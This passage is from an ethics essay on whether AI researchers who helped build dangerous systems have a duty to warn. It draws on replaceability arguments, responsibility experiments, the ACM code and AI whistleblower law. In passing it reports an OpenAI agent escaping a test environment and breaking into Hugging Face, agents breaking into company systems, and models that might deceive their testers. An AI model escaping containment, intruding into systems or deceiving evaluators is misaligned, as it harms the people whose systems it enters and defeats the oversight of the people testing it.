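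A better objection is that delay also postpones the benefits of AI. About 60 million people die each year, or more than a million a week. Suppose there is a 99% chance that advanced AI goes well, and that it then prevents one death in ten and gives each person it saves another 20 years. A week's delay would then lose about 2.3 million person-years, more than the 1.5 million it saves. Like the 1%, these figures are invented, but they show that we can't tell from the date alone whether Hannah did harm by speeding things up.

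A change in the risk can easily matter more than a change in the date. If people have 40 years left to live on average, extinction would destroy 320 billion person-years of life. Lowering its probability from 1% to 0.999% would save 3.2 million person-years in expectation. If safety researchers could achieve that much with an extra week, the gain would outweigh the harm of postponing the benefits.

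The same calculation can support developing AI faster. Suppose a careful company develops advanced AI before its rivals and so lowers the risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.9%. This saves 320 million person-years, enough to make up for bringing the catastrophe forward by about four years. George's reasoning could then justify joining the company, provided that it is more careful and that its rivals don't speed up in response. Häggström thinks that no company can yet offer meaningful guarantees. Tests before release cannot cover every situation a model will encounter, and a sufficiently capable model might deceive its testers.

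An engineer who accepts the case for speed still has reason to warn. She believes her company should be ahead because it is careful, so evidence of carelessness undermines her reason for helping it. Sharing that evidence with a regulator may also help make the company as careful as she had thought it was.

### How replaceable AI researchers are

80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, did much to popularise replaceability. In its early days it sometimes suggested that a worker's direct impact is typically near zero, and used this as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. In 2015 it apologised for presenting such a simple picture. It now thinks that when someone turns down a skilled job, the employer often leaves the post empty because there is no suitable substitute. The person who gets an offer is also usually the best candidate, so the next one may be considerably worse.

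A largely replaceable person can therefore still make a difference. Suppose there is a 90% chance that someone else would have done Hannah's work equally well and on time, and a 10% chance that nobody would have done it and the project would have taken ten weeks longer. On average, her work brings the project forward by a week.

Hannah's replacement may also leave a vacancy elsewhere. If he would otherwise have built AI for another company, that company has to replace him in turn. The chain ends only when someone enters from outside the field or an employer leaves a post empty. Her post may therefore be easy to fill even if her refusal would leave the field as a whole with fewer workers. But if her replacement would otherwise have worked on AI safety, her refusal might do harm by drawing him away from it.

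Pay offers suggest that companies consider a few researchers very hard to replace. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. This was a rival's account, and very few people get offers that large. The offers reflect how much an employer thinks it would gain from hiring a researcher, not how much she would speed up the whole field. A company might pay heavily to get a month ahead of a competitor, or to take a researcher away from one. If she then does similar work at her new company, the danger may hardly change.

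But scientists have often made the same discovery independently. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Gottfried Leibniz developed calculus independently of Newton, whom Hinton cited as someone science would have missed for a long time. Such cases suggest that somebody will probably find an idea that is within reach, but they do not show how soon. We also tend to remember the discoveries that people made twice, and cannot easily count the ones that would have waited decades for somebody else. Altman says that technology happens because it is possible, but he gives no reason to think that it would happen just as quickly without any particular person.

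Evidence about ordinary jobs falls between these extremes. The economists Simon Jäger and Jörg Heining studied how German firms responded to about 34,000 unexpected deaths among their workers. On average, the firms raised the pay of the remaining staff, which suggests they could not simply hire equally good substitutes from outside. Sudden deaths are useful evidence because, unlike resignations, they are seldom related to how the firm is doing. But most of these workers had little in common with AI researchers, and a rise in colleagues' pay does not measure how long a firm's projects were delayed.

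AI may be making some researchers more replaceable. Anthropic has said publicly that its model Claude writes much of the company's code. But writing code is only part of research, so this doesn't mean Claude could replace the same share of the staff. If Claude takes over routine tasks, the company may need fewer junior engineers, but it may depend even more on the people who choose what to investigate and check the results.

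An engineer who helped to build Claude also can't easily excuse herself by saying that Claude can now do her job. If it can, that is partly because of her work, and she would still have her duty to warn even if Claude took over her tasks.

How well the excuse works depends on the kind of builder. The founder of a method may have brought it forward by years, but is probably replaceable in the long run, since others are usually working on similar problems. Hinton's estimate of "a week or two" might be right, although nobody can check it. A founder also tends to be famous, so the side effects Glover describes are large, because other scientists notice whether she joins a project or refuses.

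Judging by pay offers, the senior researchers who direct today's projects seem the hardest to replace quickly. They also influence how careful a project is, so replacing one with her likely successor could raise or lower the risk. A senior researcher therefore needs to know who that successor would be before she can use the excuse that someone else would have done it. 80,000 Hours suggests starting by asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you.

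The excuse is most convincing when junior engineers use it. They have little control over the pace or direction of the work, many qualified people want their jobs, and software already does some of the work. A junior engineer may be right that her refusal would have changed almost nothing. But she has since seen test results that the runner-up for her job has not.

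## Experiments on how people judge replaceable contributors

Experiments suggest that most people hold an engineer only somewhat less responsible for her work if she says that someone else would have done it.

### Building a ship

In *If not me, then who?*, the psychologists Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) asked people to imagine villages where building a ship takes one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. Craftspeople are often busy, but a village can build its ship if at least one person from each trade is free. Participants saw which three people had built a ship and how many others in the village practised each trade. They rated how responsible each of the three was for the ship, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). The three always contributed equally and differed only in how easily the village could have replaced them.

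To calculate replaceability, Wu and Gerstenberg start from the probability *pᵢ* that replacement *i* would have said yes:

replaceability = 1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*).

The product is the probability that every possible replacement would have said no. Suppose each spare carpenter has a 50% chance of being free. With one spare carpenter, replaceability is 0.5. With three, the chance that all of them are busy is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so replaceability is 0.875. Multiplying the chances assumes they are independent. This may not hold for AI researchers, since a scandal at a company could put off all the candidates for a job at once.

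Fifty people rated craftspeople in the first experiment. Their ratings fitted the formula best if each replacement had a 40% chance of being free.

| Possible replacements | Replaceability if each has a 50% chance | Replaceability if each has a 40% chance | Rating predicted by the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 88 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 77 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 70 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.784 | 66 |

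The fitted rating falls by about 28 points, to about 60, for someone who would certainly have been replaced. That figure is an extrapolation, because nobody in the experiment had more than three possible replacements. The first possible replacement lowers the rating most, and each further one lowers it less. If people judge engineers the same way, it would make little difference whether fifty or five hundred others could have done Hannah's job.

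Participants disagreed about whether replaceability mattered. For 18 of the 50, the best-fitting model gave all three helpers equal responsibility regardless of how replaceable they were. One participant explained that a ship needs all three trades, so the helpers share equally in the success however many replacements were available.

The other participants might have considered only the number of possible replacements, so Wu and Gerstenberg told a new group how busy each replacement was. Someone with four replacements who were probably free scored 63.3 on average, compared with 69.5 for someone whose four replacements were probably busy. So people did consider how likely a replacement was. The effect was smaller this time, with a fitted fall of only about 13 points at full replaceability. The fall was about 16 points in a third experiment, which also varied how busy the helpers had been.

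Wu and Gerstenberg also ran all three experiments with machines, asking other participants how responsible each gear was for making a machine work. Spare gears lowered these ratings too. People don't think gears have duties or deserve excuses, so the ratings seem to measure how much a part mattered to the result. Wu and Gerstenberg accept this, saying that their model describes causal responsibility and that moral responsibility also depends on a person's character and state of mind. We therefore can't infer from a rating of 60 that a replaceable engineer has about two-thirds of an irreplaceable one's duty to warn.

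The paper originally said that participants were randomly assigned to rate either craftspeople or gears. Wu and Gerstenberg (2025) withdrew this claim in *Corrigendum to ‘If not me, then who?’*, because in each experiment the first 50 people had rated craftspeople and the next 50 had rated gears. The lack of random assignment weakens comparisons between the ratings of craftspeople and gears. It weakens the main finding much less, because every participant rated craftspeople (or gears) with different numbers of replacements.

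### Blame for a failure

All the villages succeeded in building their ships, so participants were judging credit for a good outcome, whereas the excuse that someone else would have done it is usually given for a bad one. Wu and Gerstenberg expect replaceability to reduce blame as it reduces credit, but they did not test this. They also cite evidence that people's judgements of blame tend to be more extreme than their judgements of praise.

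*Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) studied blame directly. Participants read about a team of four chefs in a television contest. Two chefs each make a starter, one makes the main course and one makes the dessert. The team wins if the main course, the dessert and at least one starter are good. The two starter chefs are *substitutes*, because one good starter is enough. A starter chef and the main-course chef are *complements*, because the team needs both a good starter and a good main course.

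Participants rated how much they blamed a chef whose starter had failed, on a seven-point scale. The dessert was also bad in every case, so the team would have lost even if her starter had been perfect, but participants still blamed her. Her blame rating was 5.55 when all four chefs failed and 5.43 when the main course was good, a difference that was not significant. It was only 4.46 when the other starter was good, which made her contribution unnecessary.

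Zultan and colleagues found the same pattern in a computer game with the same structure. They added a case in which two players who could substitute for each other both failed, and a success by either would have won the game. Each was *pivotal*, meaning that the result depended on what she did. Blame for one of them was 6.95 out of 10, compared with 5.75 when everyone failed and 3.69 when her substitute succeeded.

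A warning and an official who acts on it are complements, since neither achieves much without the other. If people judge silence as they judged the chefs' failures, they will blame a silent engineer somewhat more when a regulator was ready to act than when he would have ignored her. But the chefs were trying to succeed, while the engineer chose to keep quiet, and Zultan and colleagues acknowledge that intentions and foresight also affect how people assign responsibility.

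In *A Theory of Causal Responsibility Attribution*, the economist Engl (2022) presents a formal theory in which having substitutes dilutes a person's responsibility but having complements does not. The theory also covers harm that could have happened but did not, as when a reckless driver hits nobody, so it is more relevant to AI than the cases about ships and dinners are. Engl asked people to rate responsibility in four short scenarios, and their ratings differed in the directions the theory predicted.

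### Influence over others

Some contributors also affect what other people do. Hinton, for example, may have been replaceable as an inventor but may still have drawn many people into the field. *Responsibility for influencing others*, by Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu, described a club whose five members vote on proposals, with some members able to see another's vote before casting their own. Although each member had one vote, those who knew that others would see their vote scored 8.34 out of 10 for responsibility. Members who did not know that others could see their vote scored 7.90, and those who voted independently scored 7.57.

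In another of their experiments, mentors advised other members how to vote. Mentors scored 8.29 and independent voters 7.32, and mentors scored higher when more people followed their advice. Whether the proposal passed or failed made no clear difference, though a failed club proposal is much less serious than a disaster.

These differences are small, and some depend on how the data are analysed. When Hu and colleagues reanalysed the data in a way that allowed more for differences between participants, influential people still scored higher than independent voters, but there was no longer clear evidence of a gap between influential people who knew about their influence and those who did not. If the main result applies to AI, a famous researcher who could easily have been replaced may still seem more responsible than an equally replaceable junior colleague.

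### Ten euros or a mouse

People may act differently when money is at stake than their judgments of a fictional carpenter suggest. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) offered 252 people a choice between €10 and saving a healthy young mouse. They showed participants a video of mice dying in gas so that everyone understood the choice.

Some participants each decided alone whether to kill one mouse. Others decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the rest of their group had chosen. Each group member who chose to kill received €10, and a single such choice would kill all eight of the group's mice. Of those who decided alone, 46.0% chose to kill, compared with 58.6% of those in groups, and every group lost all its mice. The difference is fairly large considering that a group member whose choice decided the outcome would kill eight mice rather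 than one.

(The mice were surplus animals that a laboratory would otherwise have gassed, so the experiment saved many of them. Participants learned this only afterwards, so it could not have been their reason for choosing the money.)

A second experiment replaced the mice with donations to a charity for children with cancer. People could keep €10 or let the charity have €15. When they decided alone, 39.7% kept the money. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled a donation of €120, 58.3% kept it, and no group made its donation. Everyone then unexpectedly had to choose again. The selfish share rose by another 12.5 percentage points in the groups, whose members had learned that their donation was lost, but barely changed among people deciding alone.

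Falk and colleagues attribute the results to people's beliefs about whether their own choice would decide the outcome. Suppose Eva thinks the death of eight mice is as bad as losing €50. If she is certain that her choice will decide their fate, she should turn down the €10. If she thinks there is only a 10% chance that the other seven will all spare the mice, refusing prevents a loss worth €5 on average, so she takes the money. Consistent with this reasoning, participants chose killing less often when they thought it more likely that the others would all spare the mice (rank correlation −0.54).

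A correlation like this could also arise because people expect others to choose as they do, so someone who has already decided to take the money may assume that the rest will too. To see whether people were adopting convenient beliefs, Falk and colleagues asked uninvolved observers to predict the choices in the charity experiment. On average, the observers' predictions were close to those of the people deciding. People who thought they were less pivotal in the second round than in the first were also more likely to choose selfishly in the second. Beliefs therefore probably affected behaviour, although the experiments did not vary them independently.

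Eva's reasoning may be sound for her alone, but a group does badly when everyone follows it. Each person who takes the money makes the others less likely to be pivotal, which gives them more reason to take it too. Falk and colleagues estimate that the average group member ended up about €65 worse off than if everyone had refused, counting the mice's deaths at the value participants seemed to place on them.

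The groups are a better model of overdetermination than of replaceability, because several people could choose killing at once. In a version of the charity experiment that models replaceability more closely, eight people chose in turn, each seeing the earlier choices. The person who goes first resembles a scientist who thinks that a rival will soon do the work if she doesn't. In the first round, 43.3% of the people who went first kept the money, not significantly more than the share of people who kept it when deciding alone. In the second round, after nearly every group had lost its donation, 76.7% did. Only 30 people went first, so these percentages are rough, but people seem to have relied on the excuse much more once they had evidence that others would be selfish.

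Some people did not use the excuse. In the mouse experiment, 17.9% of the group members who were sure that their choice would change nothing still refused the money. When people chose in turn, only 8 of the 153 who knew that the donation was already lost refused the money.

Markets may encourage the excuse as well. Wu and Gerstenberg describe a 2013 experiment by Falk and Szech in which more people were willing to have a mouse killed for money when they traded in a market than when they decided individually. A trader can tell herself that somebody else will make the deal if she doesn't. But trading differs from deciding alone in other ways, such as having to agree with another person, so this result by itself does not show that the excuse was the cause.

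### From judgements to duties

An excuse can change how people feel and behave even when it isn't a good one. Some firing squads give one member a blank cartridge, so that each can think he may not have fired a fatal shot. This may comfort them, but the prisoner still dies. Falk and colleagues also quote Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, who went to prison for his part in hiding the energy company's losses. He said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

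Still, philosophers who argue about the excuse rely heavily on what seems right in particular cases, so other people's judgments about such cases are worth knowing. The ratings fit Barry's view that contributors who make no difference owe less than those who do. But participants in the ship experiments never rated the craftspeople who stayed at home, so the results cannot show whether people see a replaceable contributor as closer to an irreplaceable one or to a bystander.

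Wu and Gerstenberg also suggest that replaceability might affect how people judge failures to act. In their example, Alice goes on holiday and asks one of her three neighbours to water her plants, but he forgets and the plants die. Wu and Gerstenberg think he seems less responsible if the other two would have forgotten as well. They did not test this, but if it is right, people may be lenient towards an engineer who kept quiet about a danger when all her colleagues would have done the same.

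That leniency would be a poor guide for an engineer who is still deciding whether to speak. Her colleagues' silence might reduce her blame after a disaster, but if she expects them to stay silent, she has a stronger reason to try to prevent one, because hers would be the only warning.

None of these experiments measured what people think a contributor should do next, or how much she should give up to warn others. A direct test could describe three people who discover the same fault in an AI model: an engineer who was easy to replace, an engineer who was not, and an outside tester who had no part in building it. Participants would say how much income each should be willing to lose to make the fault public. If they expected the same sacrifice from both engineers but a smaller one from the tester, that would suggest people think contributing strengthens the duty to warn and being replaceable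 does not weaken it.

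## What the duty would ask of an AI researcher

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, worked on attention, a technique that led to today's language models. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, a 2023 essay, he writes that he was "wrong and short-sighted" to ignore the harmful uses of his research. He had read a draft of a 2019 book about losing control of AI and understood its argument, but he carried on because human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, until ChatGPT changed his mind. He writes that researchers are racing to build systems nobody knows how to control, "myself included until now". Time's *Yoshua Bengio* quotes him comparing the experience to being told that you have been building a bomb.

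Bengio later warned people, including the US Senate, and as a famous professor he could probably do so without risking his livelihood. An engineer like Hannah, who found that her company's tests miss a serious fault, can't count on that. If she has a duty to warn, she needs to know what it requires.

The code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, includes two duties in its principle on avoiding harm. People responsible for unintended harm must undo or mitigate it as much as possible, and everyone who works in computing must report "any signs of system risks that might result in harm" (ACM, 2018). Only the duty to mitigate depends on having contributed to the harm. An outside tester who noticed the fault would have to report it just as Hannah must, but only Hannah and her colleagues would also have to help fix it.

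The code has little force of its own. According to Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), the association disciplined or expelled a few members under its previous code, but now prefers to talk to people who break the rules. The association will not punish Hannah for keeping quiet and cannot protect her job if she speaks.

### What to disclose

Hannah could give the public her general opinion that AI is dangerous, or she could reveal the specific fault. A formula of Bengio's helps to show why the fault is usually more useful. In a set of questions and answers about catastrophic risk, Bengio asks experts to estimate the probability of four statements, assuming that society and its regulations don't change much:

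- *A*: within 10 years, we will know how to build a superhuman AI system that a midsize company can afford.
- *B*: if so, someone will deliberately tell such a system to do something catastrophic.
- *C*: if A is true, someone will instruct such a system in a way that makes it autonomous and gives it dangerous goals.
- *D*: even if A happens, followed by B or C, existing defences will protect us.

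The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

*P*(A) × [1 − (1 − *P*(B)) × (1 − *P*(C))] × (1 − *P*(D)).

The middle term is the probability that at least one of B and C happens, assuming they are independent. Suppose Hannah's estimates are 50%, 40%, 30% and 80%. The risk is then 0.5 × 0.58 × 0.2, or 5.8%. If she announces only that she puts the risk at about 6%, people learn her estimate but can't check it.

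Suppose the fault Hannah found is in a test of her company's defences and lowers her estimate for D from 80% to 60%. Her figure for the overall risk doubles to 11.6%. A sceptic who thinks A very unlikely may have started with a risk of 0.1%, but if he shared her view of the defences, he should double his figure too. Her evidence is useful to him even though he rejects her general opinion.

Insiders at AI companies know many things that the public does not. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. Information is lacking, it says, about how companies acquire data, keep their systems safe and secure, and test models before release, and about what effects the models have afterwards. An engineer who works on any of these can probably tell outsiders something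 new.

General opinions still have some value. If most of a company's safety staff thought its next model was too dangerous to release, a regulator would want to know, even if none of them could point to a decisive test. But their opinion would be more useful if they gave reasons and said what would change their minds.

Specific evidence can also be dangerous. Suppose Hannah finds a prompt that makes the model explain how to make a virus more infectious. If she publishes the prompt, terrorists could use it. She could instead tell the public that the safeguard failed in 30 of 100 attempts, and give the prompt only to the company and a regulator. The ACM code supports this approach. It counts unjustified disclosure of information as a harm, and lets members break confidentiality only to reveal evidence that someone has violated the law, an organisation's rules or the code itself. Even then,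 they should give the details only to "appropriate authorities".

### How sure she must be

The code asks members to report "any signs" of risk, which suggests they need very little evidence. But it also warns that "capricious or misguided reporting of risks can itself be harmful", and tells them to assess the situation carefully first. False alarms waste the time of the few officials who understand AI, and make them less likely to believe the next report.

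The final text of Principle 1.2 of the ACM code is less demanding than a draft reproduced by Becker (2018) in *An analysis of Principle 1.2 in the new ACM Code Of Ethics*. Under the draft, members had to "thoroughly assess all relevant aspects" before reporting. An engineer who sees only part of a project could seldom do that, so the draft would rarely have allowed her to report anything.

Careful assessment matters because alarming results are often misleading. Suppose that 5% of models are deceptive, and that a test for deception flags 80% of deceptive models but also 10% of honest ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test would flag 40 deceptive ones and 95 honest ones. If Hannah's model fails the test, there is a 40 in 135 chance, or about 30%, that it is deceptive. She would probably be wrong if she announced that her company had built a deceptive model, but she could accurately say that the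 model had failed a test that one in ten honest models also fails.

Hannah therefore needs to be confident that she is describing the evidence accurately, but she can be very unsure whether a catastrophe will follow. Bengio similarly says that scientists shouldn't make claims they cannot support, but that people making decisions should take precautions under uncertainty. He cites a 1939 disagreement between Szilard and the physicist Enrico Fermi about a possible nuclear chain reaction. Fermi thought it conservative to play down a 10% possibility, whereas Szilard thought it conservative to assume that the reaction would happen and prepare for it. Hannah can avoid unsupported claims and still urge precaution by reporting a 30% chance as 30% and asking the company to delay the release while someone investigates.

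Becker's broader complaint is that the code lets people who cause harm on purpose decide for themselves whether the harm is justified. Researchers need an ethics board's approval to experiment on people, and he thinks computing professionals often need outside approval too. His argument also applies to warnings. Hannah has an interest in believing that her work is safe, and if she is angry with her manager, she may overestimate the danger. Asking a colleague to repeat the test, or giving the results to someone independent, would guard against both mistakes.

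### Whom to tell, and when

The ACM code says professionals should consider challenging a bad rule through existing channels before they break it, and that it may be necessary to "blow the whistle" if leaders do not act. Starting with those channels is usually sensible, because the people who run the tests can fix them fastest. William LeMessurier could reasonably begin with the bank that owned the tower he had engineered, because it was able and willing to strengthen the joints.

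If Hannah's managers do nothing, she should look for someone else who can act, such as a regulator with the power to delay a release or the people the fault would harm. The intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, shows why she should consider telling potential victims. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the platform. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was behind it, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible. Anyone at OpenAI who had noticed beforehand that the test environment was insecure could have helped most by telling the colleagues who ran it. Once the agent had escaped, it would have been most useful to tell someone at Hugging Face.

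The public needs to know when officials and managers have had a fair chance to act and have not, or when the decision is one for the public to make. A regulator can quietly settle a technical question, such as whether a test is faulty. But the public should decide whether a company may expose everyone to a 1% chance of disaster for the sake of faster medical research, because a regulator who approved the risk in secret would be deciding for people who might object.

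Hannah's timetable depends on when the danger becomes hard to reverse. If the release is next week, she might give her managers two days. If the fault affects only a model that is a year from completion, she can give them months. Either way, she should set a date, because a manager who keeps promising to look into it can delay her until the model is on sale. She also shouldn't wait until she has every fact, as OpenAI learned from the Medicare break-in.

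### Other ways to make up for the work

A researcher who regrets her part in building dangerous AI might prefer to make up for it in some way other than warning the public. She could resign, work on safety, give money away or refuse particular tasks.

Resigning ends Hannah's contribution to future models, but it does nothing about those she has already built. It also cuts her off from new evidence. If she resigns quietly, the company keeps its faulty test and loses the one person who has complained about it.

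Unlike a warning, safety work can reduce the danger directly. An engineer who repairs a faulty test does more than one who only reports it. But her repair helps only if the company uses it, and a company that knows its models are safer may decide to build more powerful ones. Moving to a safety team also doesn't give the public the evidence she acquired on her old team.

Donating money suits wealthy researchers who know nothing about the danger that the public doesn't. A former engineer with valuable shares could pay for independent testing or for lawyers to advise whistleblowers, and might do more good that way than by repeating what newspapers have already reported. But if she is one of three people who know about a hidden fault, a donation is a poor substitute for revealing it.

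A researcher who refuses particular tasks can stop doing the most harmful part of her work while keeping her access. She might keep improving the model's translation but refuse to make it better at hacking. The company may just give the task to a colleague if she alone refuses, but many refusals together can change what it does. Becker notes that Google withdrew from a Pentagon project after its employees protested.

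The duty to warn is strongest when other people need information that only the researcher and a few others have. When she has nothing new to tell them, she may do more to reduce the danger by working on safety or donating money, and she has no reason to feel that she has taken the easy option.

### Whether she may warn and go on building

Many of the people who have warned about AI were building it at the time. In September 2026 several heads of AI companies called for slower progress while their companies went on training models. To a critic this looks like hypocrisy. A driver who sounds his horn to warn pedestrians still has to slow down. If Hannah believes her company's next model might kill millions of people, warning them doesn't explain why she is still helping to build it. Her salary also gives her a reason to soften what she says.

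The company heads can reply that they want a rule for everyone. A factory owner may support a law against dumping waste even though he would go bankrupt if he alone stopped dumping. This is consistent, provided that he would obey the law and does not secretly lobby against it. But the defence is weaker for people who could slow down without losing much, which might include the heads of a company with a large lead over its rivals.

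An employee has a different defence, that staying gives her evidence. Suppose another year of Hannah's work would cause 20 deaths on average, and a warning as useful as her last one would save 400 lives. On these invented figures, staying saves lives on balance if she has more than a 5% chance of finding and reporting another such fault. The defence applies only to employees who look for faults, so someone who spends her days making the model faster and never sees a test result cannot use it.

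People who think it is wrong to cause deaths to prevent more deaths will reject the calculation. They can still accept that Hannah may stay if she moves to work that doesn't add to the danger, such as testing. The hardest person to defend is the engineer who says publicly that nobody should build a certain system, learns nothing from her job that she could pass on, and builds the system anyway. Her warning may be true and useful, but it doesn't excuse her work on the system.

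Researchers who leave can warn the public more credibly, because leaving shows that they were willing to give something up, but those who stay can be better informed. A group of colleagues may have both advantages if some leave and give the warning while others stay and confirm or correct it.

### What speaking costs

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) quotes their complaint that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

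When Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, left OpenAI that year, he had refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, putting at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreements. Publicity protected him where the law offered little protection, but journalists might not have covered an unknown engineer with a less dramatic story.

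Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her objections had nothing to do with her dismissal. She denies the accusation. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and neither can an employee wondering whether to raise an objection.

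Since 2024 legislators have begun to offer AI workers more protection, although it is still patchy:

- California's law on advanced AI, known as SB 53, protects people who disclose safety risks. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the risk must be of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group of people who qualify.
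- The European Union's AI Act extends the Union's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive protects people who go public only in certain cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report or the public interest is in imminent danger.
- The United States has no federal law that protects private employees who warn about lawful but dangerous AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect them in May 2025. He tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

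Grassley's bill would cover current and former employees and contractors who reasonably believe that AI poses a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used this test for decades to protect government employees, and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. Legisletter's *S. 1792* explains that a worker could take her warning to Congress, the Justice Department or her own boss, but does not list newspapers. It adds that if the company retaliated, she could win back her job and twice her lost pay.

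Grassley and Senator Chris Coons have also proposed adding nearly identical protections to the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the Senate had not started debating that bill by early November because a vote to begin had failed in July by 50 to 46. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers as still arguing over what to put in the final version at the end of the month. If Congress passes neither bill before its term ends in January, the sponsors will have to start again in the new Congress.

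Legal protection affects what people owe as well as what they risk. If Hannah could report the fault to a regulator without losing her job, she would sacrifice almost nothing. The caterer who finds a test report in a meeting room would also sacrifice almost nothing with the same protection, so both should report it. Having helped build the system makes the most difference to what someone owes when the law doesn't protect them, and Grassley's bill would still leave many warnings to the public unprotected.

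It is hard to say exactly how much more Hannah should be willing to lose. Barry and Øverland ask a bystander for a moderate sacrifice, and Jubb would not expect a contributor to ruin herself. Honoré's principle of taking the rough with the smooth suggests an approximate measure between these limits, which is the difference between what Hannah has earned from building dangerous AI and what she would have earned in an ordinary job. If she has been paid $400,000 a year for three years and could have earned $200,000 elsewhere, the difference is $600,000 before tax. The caterer has no such gain to give up, but Hannah can hardly call it unfair if an effective warning costs her that much, since she would be no worse off than if she had never done the work.

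If what builders gained from the work determines how much they should give up, an intern who made an important discovery for a small wage should give up less than a well-paid engineer who achieved nothing, even though the intern contributed more. Gains therefore cannot explain why a builder has the duty. They only indicate how much it is fair to ask of her, and an underpaid contributor might still have to give time and effort and accept some damage to his prospects. Someone who would be deported or unable to support her children if she lost her job should not have to be the first to warn the public if a richer colleague has the same evidence.

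### Whether the public needs another warning

In 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic and publicly warned that AI might threaten humanity's existence. Financial Express' *Trump’s ‘next oil’ boom targeted in new US bill* reports that several other former AI workers gave similar warnings, and that President Trump called such fears a hoax. An engineer might reasonably think that the public has already been warned enough.

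The warnings did attract attention. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. After the November elections, more than two dozen House members formed a group to work on AI safety. In an exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote, though some may have been concerned about their electricity bills rather than the dangers of AI.

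The attention led to less action than the people giving the warnings wanted. In the week after Coxon left, the House voted on only one AI bill, which concerned the cost of powering data centres, and passed it 417 to 3. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 bills in a broader package had reached the House floor by 17 September. Coxon's share of the attention is also impossible to determine, because company heads were calling for slower progress in the same month and AI agents had broken into several companies' systems over the summer.

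If the public already knows that many experts are worried, one more worried expert may be easy to replace. The formula Wu and Gerstenberg used for carpenters can also apply to warnings. Suppose each of the 1,100 signatories has a 1% chance of repeating the general warning next month. The probability that at least one will is 1 − 0.99¹¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%, so Hannah can leave it to them. Now suppose only three of her colleagues know about the faulty test, and each has a 10% chance of reporting it. The probability that at least one will is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, so if Hannah stays silent, the fault will probably remain secret.

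The real chance may be even lower, because her colleagues don't decide independently. They work for the same managers and may have signed the same agreements, so whatever keeps one of them quiet is likely to keep the others quiet too.

Warnings can also be much harder to replace than research. When an engineer turns down a job, her employer hires someone else, but when she decides not to reveal a fault, nobody recruits another person to reveal it, and her employer may be glad of that. Even if her contribution to the work was small because many people could have made it, her evidence is valuable because few people have it.

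Even so, repeating a warning is sometimes worthwhile. If a second engineer confirms that the test is faulty, the company can no longer dismiss the first as a disgruntled employee. A general warning can also be new to a particular audience. An engineer from a small country might explain the danger in her own language to a legislator no one from an AI company has visited.

Another drawback of general warnings is that they can advertise the product. A company that calls its next model dangerously powerful is also telling investors that it is powerful, and employees who own shares may profit from that impression. Under the ACM code, professionals should be open about conflicts of interest, so Hannah should mention any shares she holds. She can also ask for something a company interested only in publicity would not want, such as delaying the release until outsiders have repeated the tests.

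Journalists may also exaggerate what she says. In May 2023 the BBC ran a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, and he complains that he never said so. Hannah can reduce this risk by writing down her evidence and its limits before she talks to anyone. Journalists will find it harder to put a headline about the end of the world on a two-page account of a test that missed a fault in a model's defences.

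A builder who has no such evidence can do more than repeat the general warning. She can ask to see the safety tests for the systems she works on, and find out why if her managers refuse. A bystander might fairly leave these questions to others, but the builder helped make the systems and works in one of the few places where anyone can answer them.
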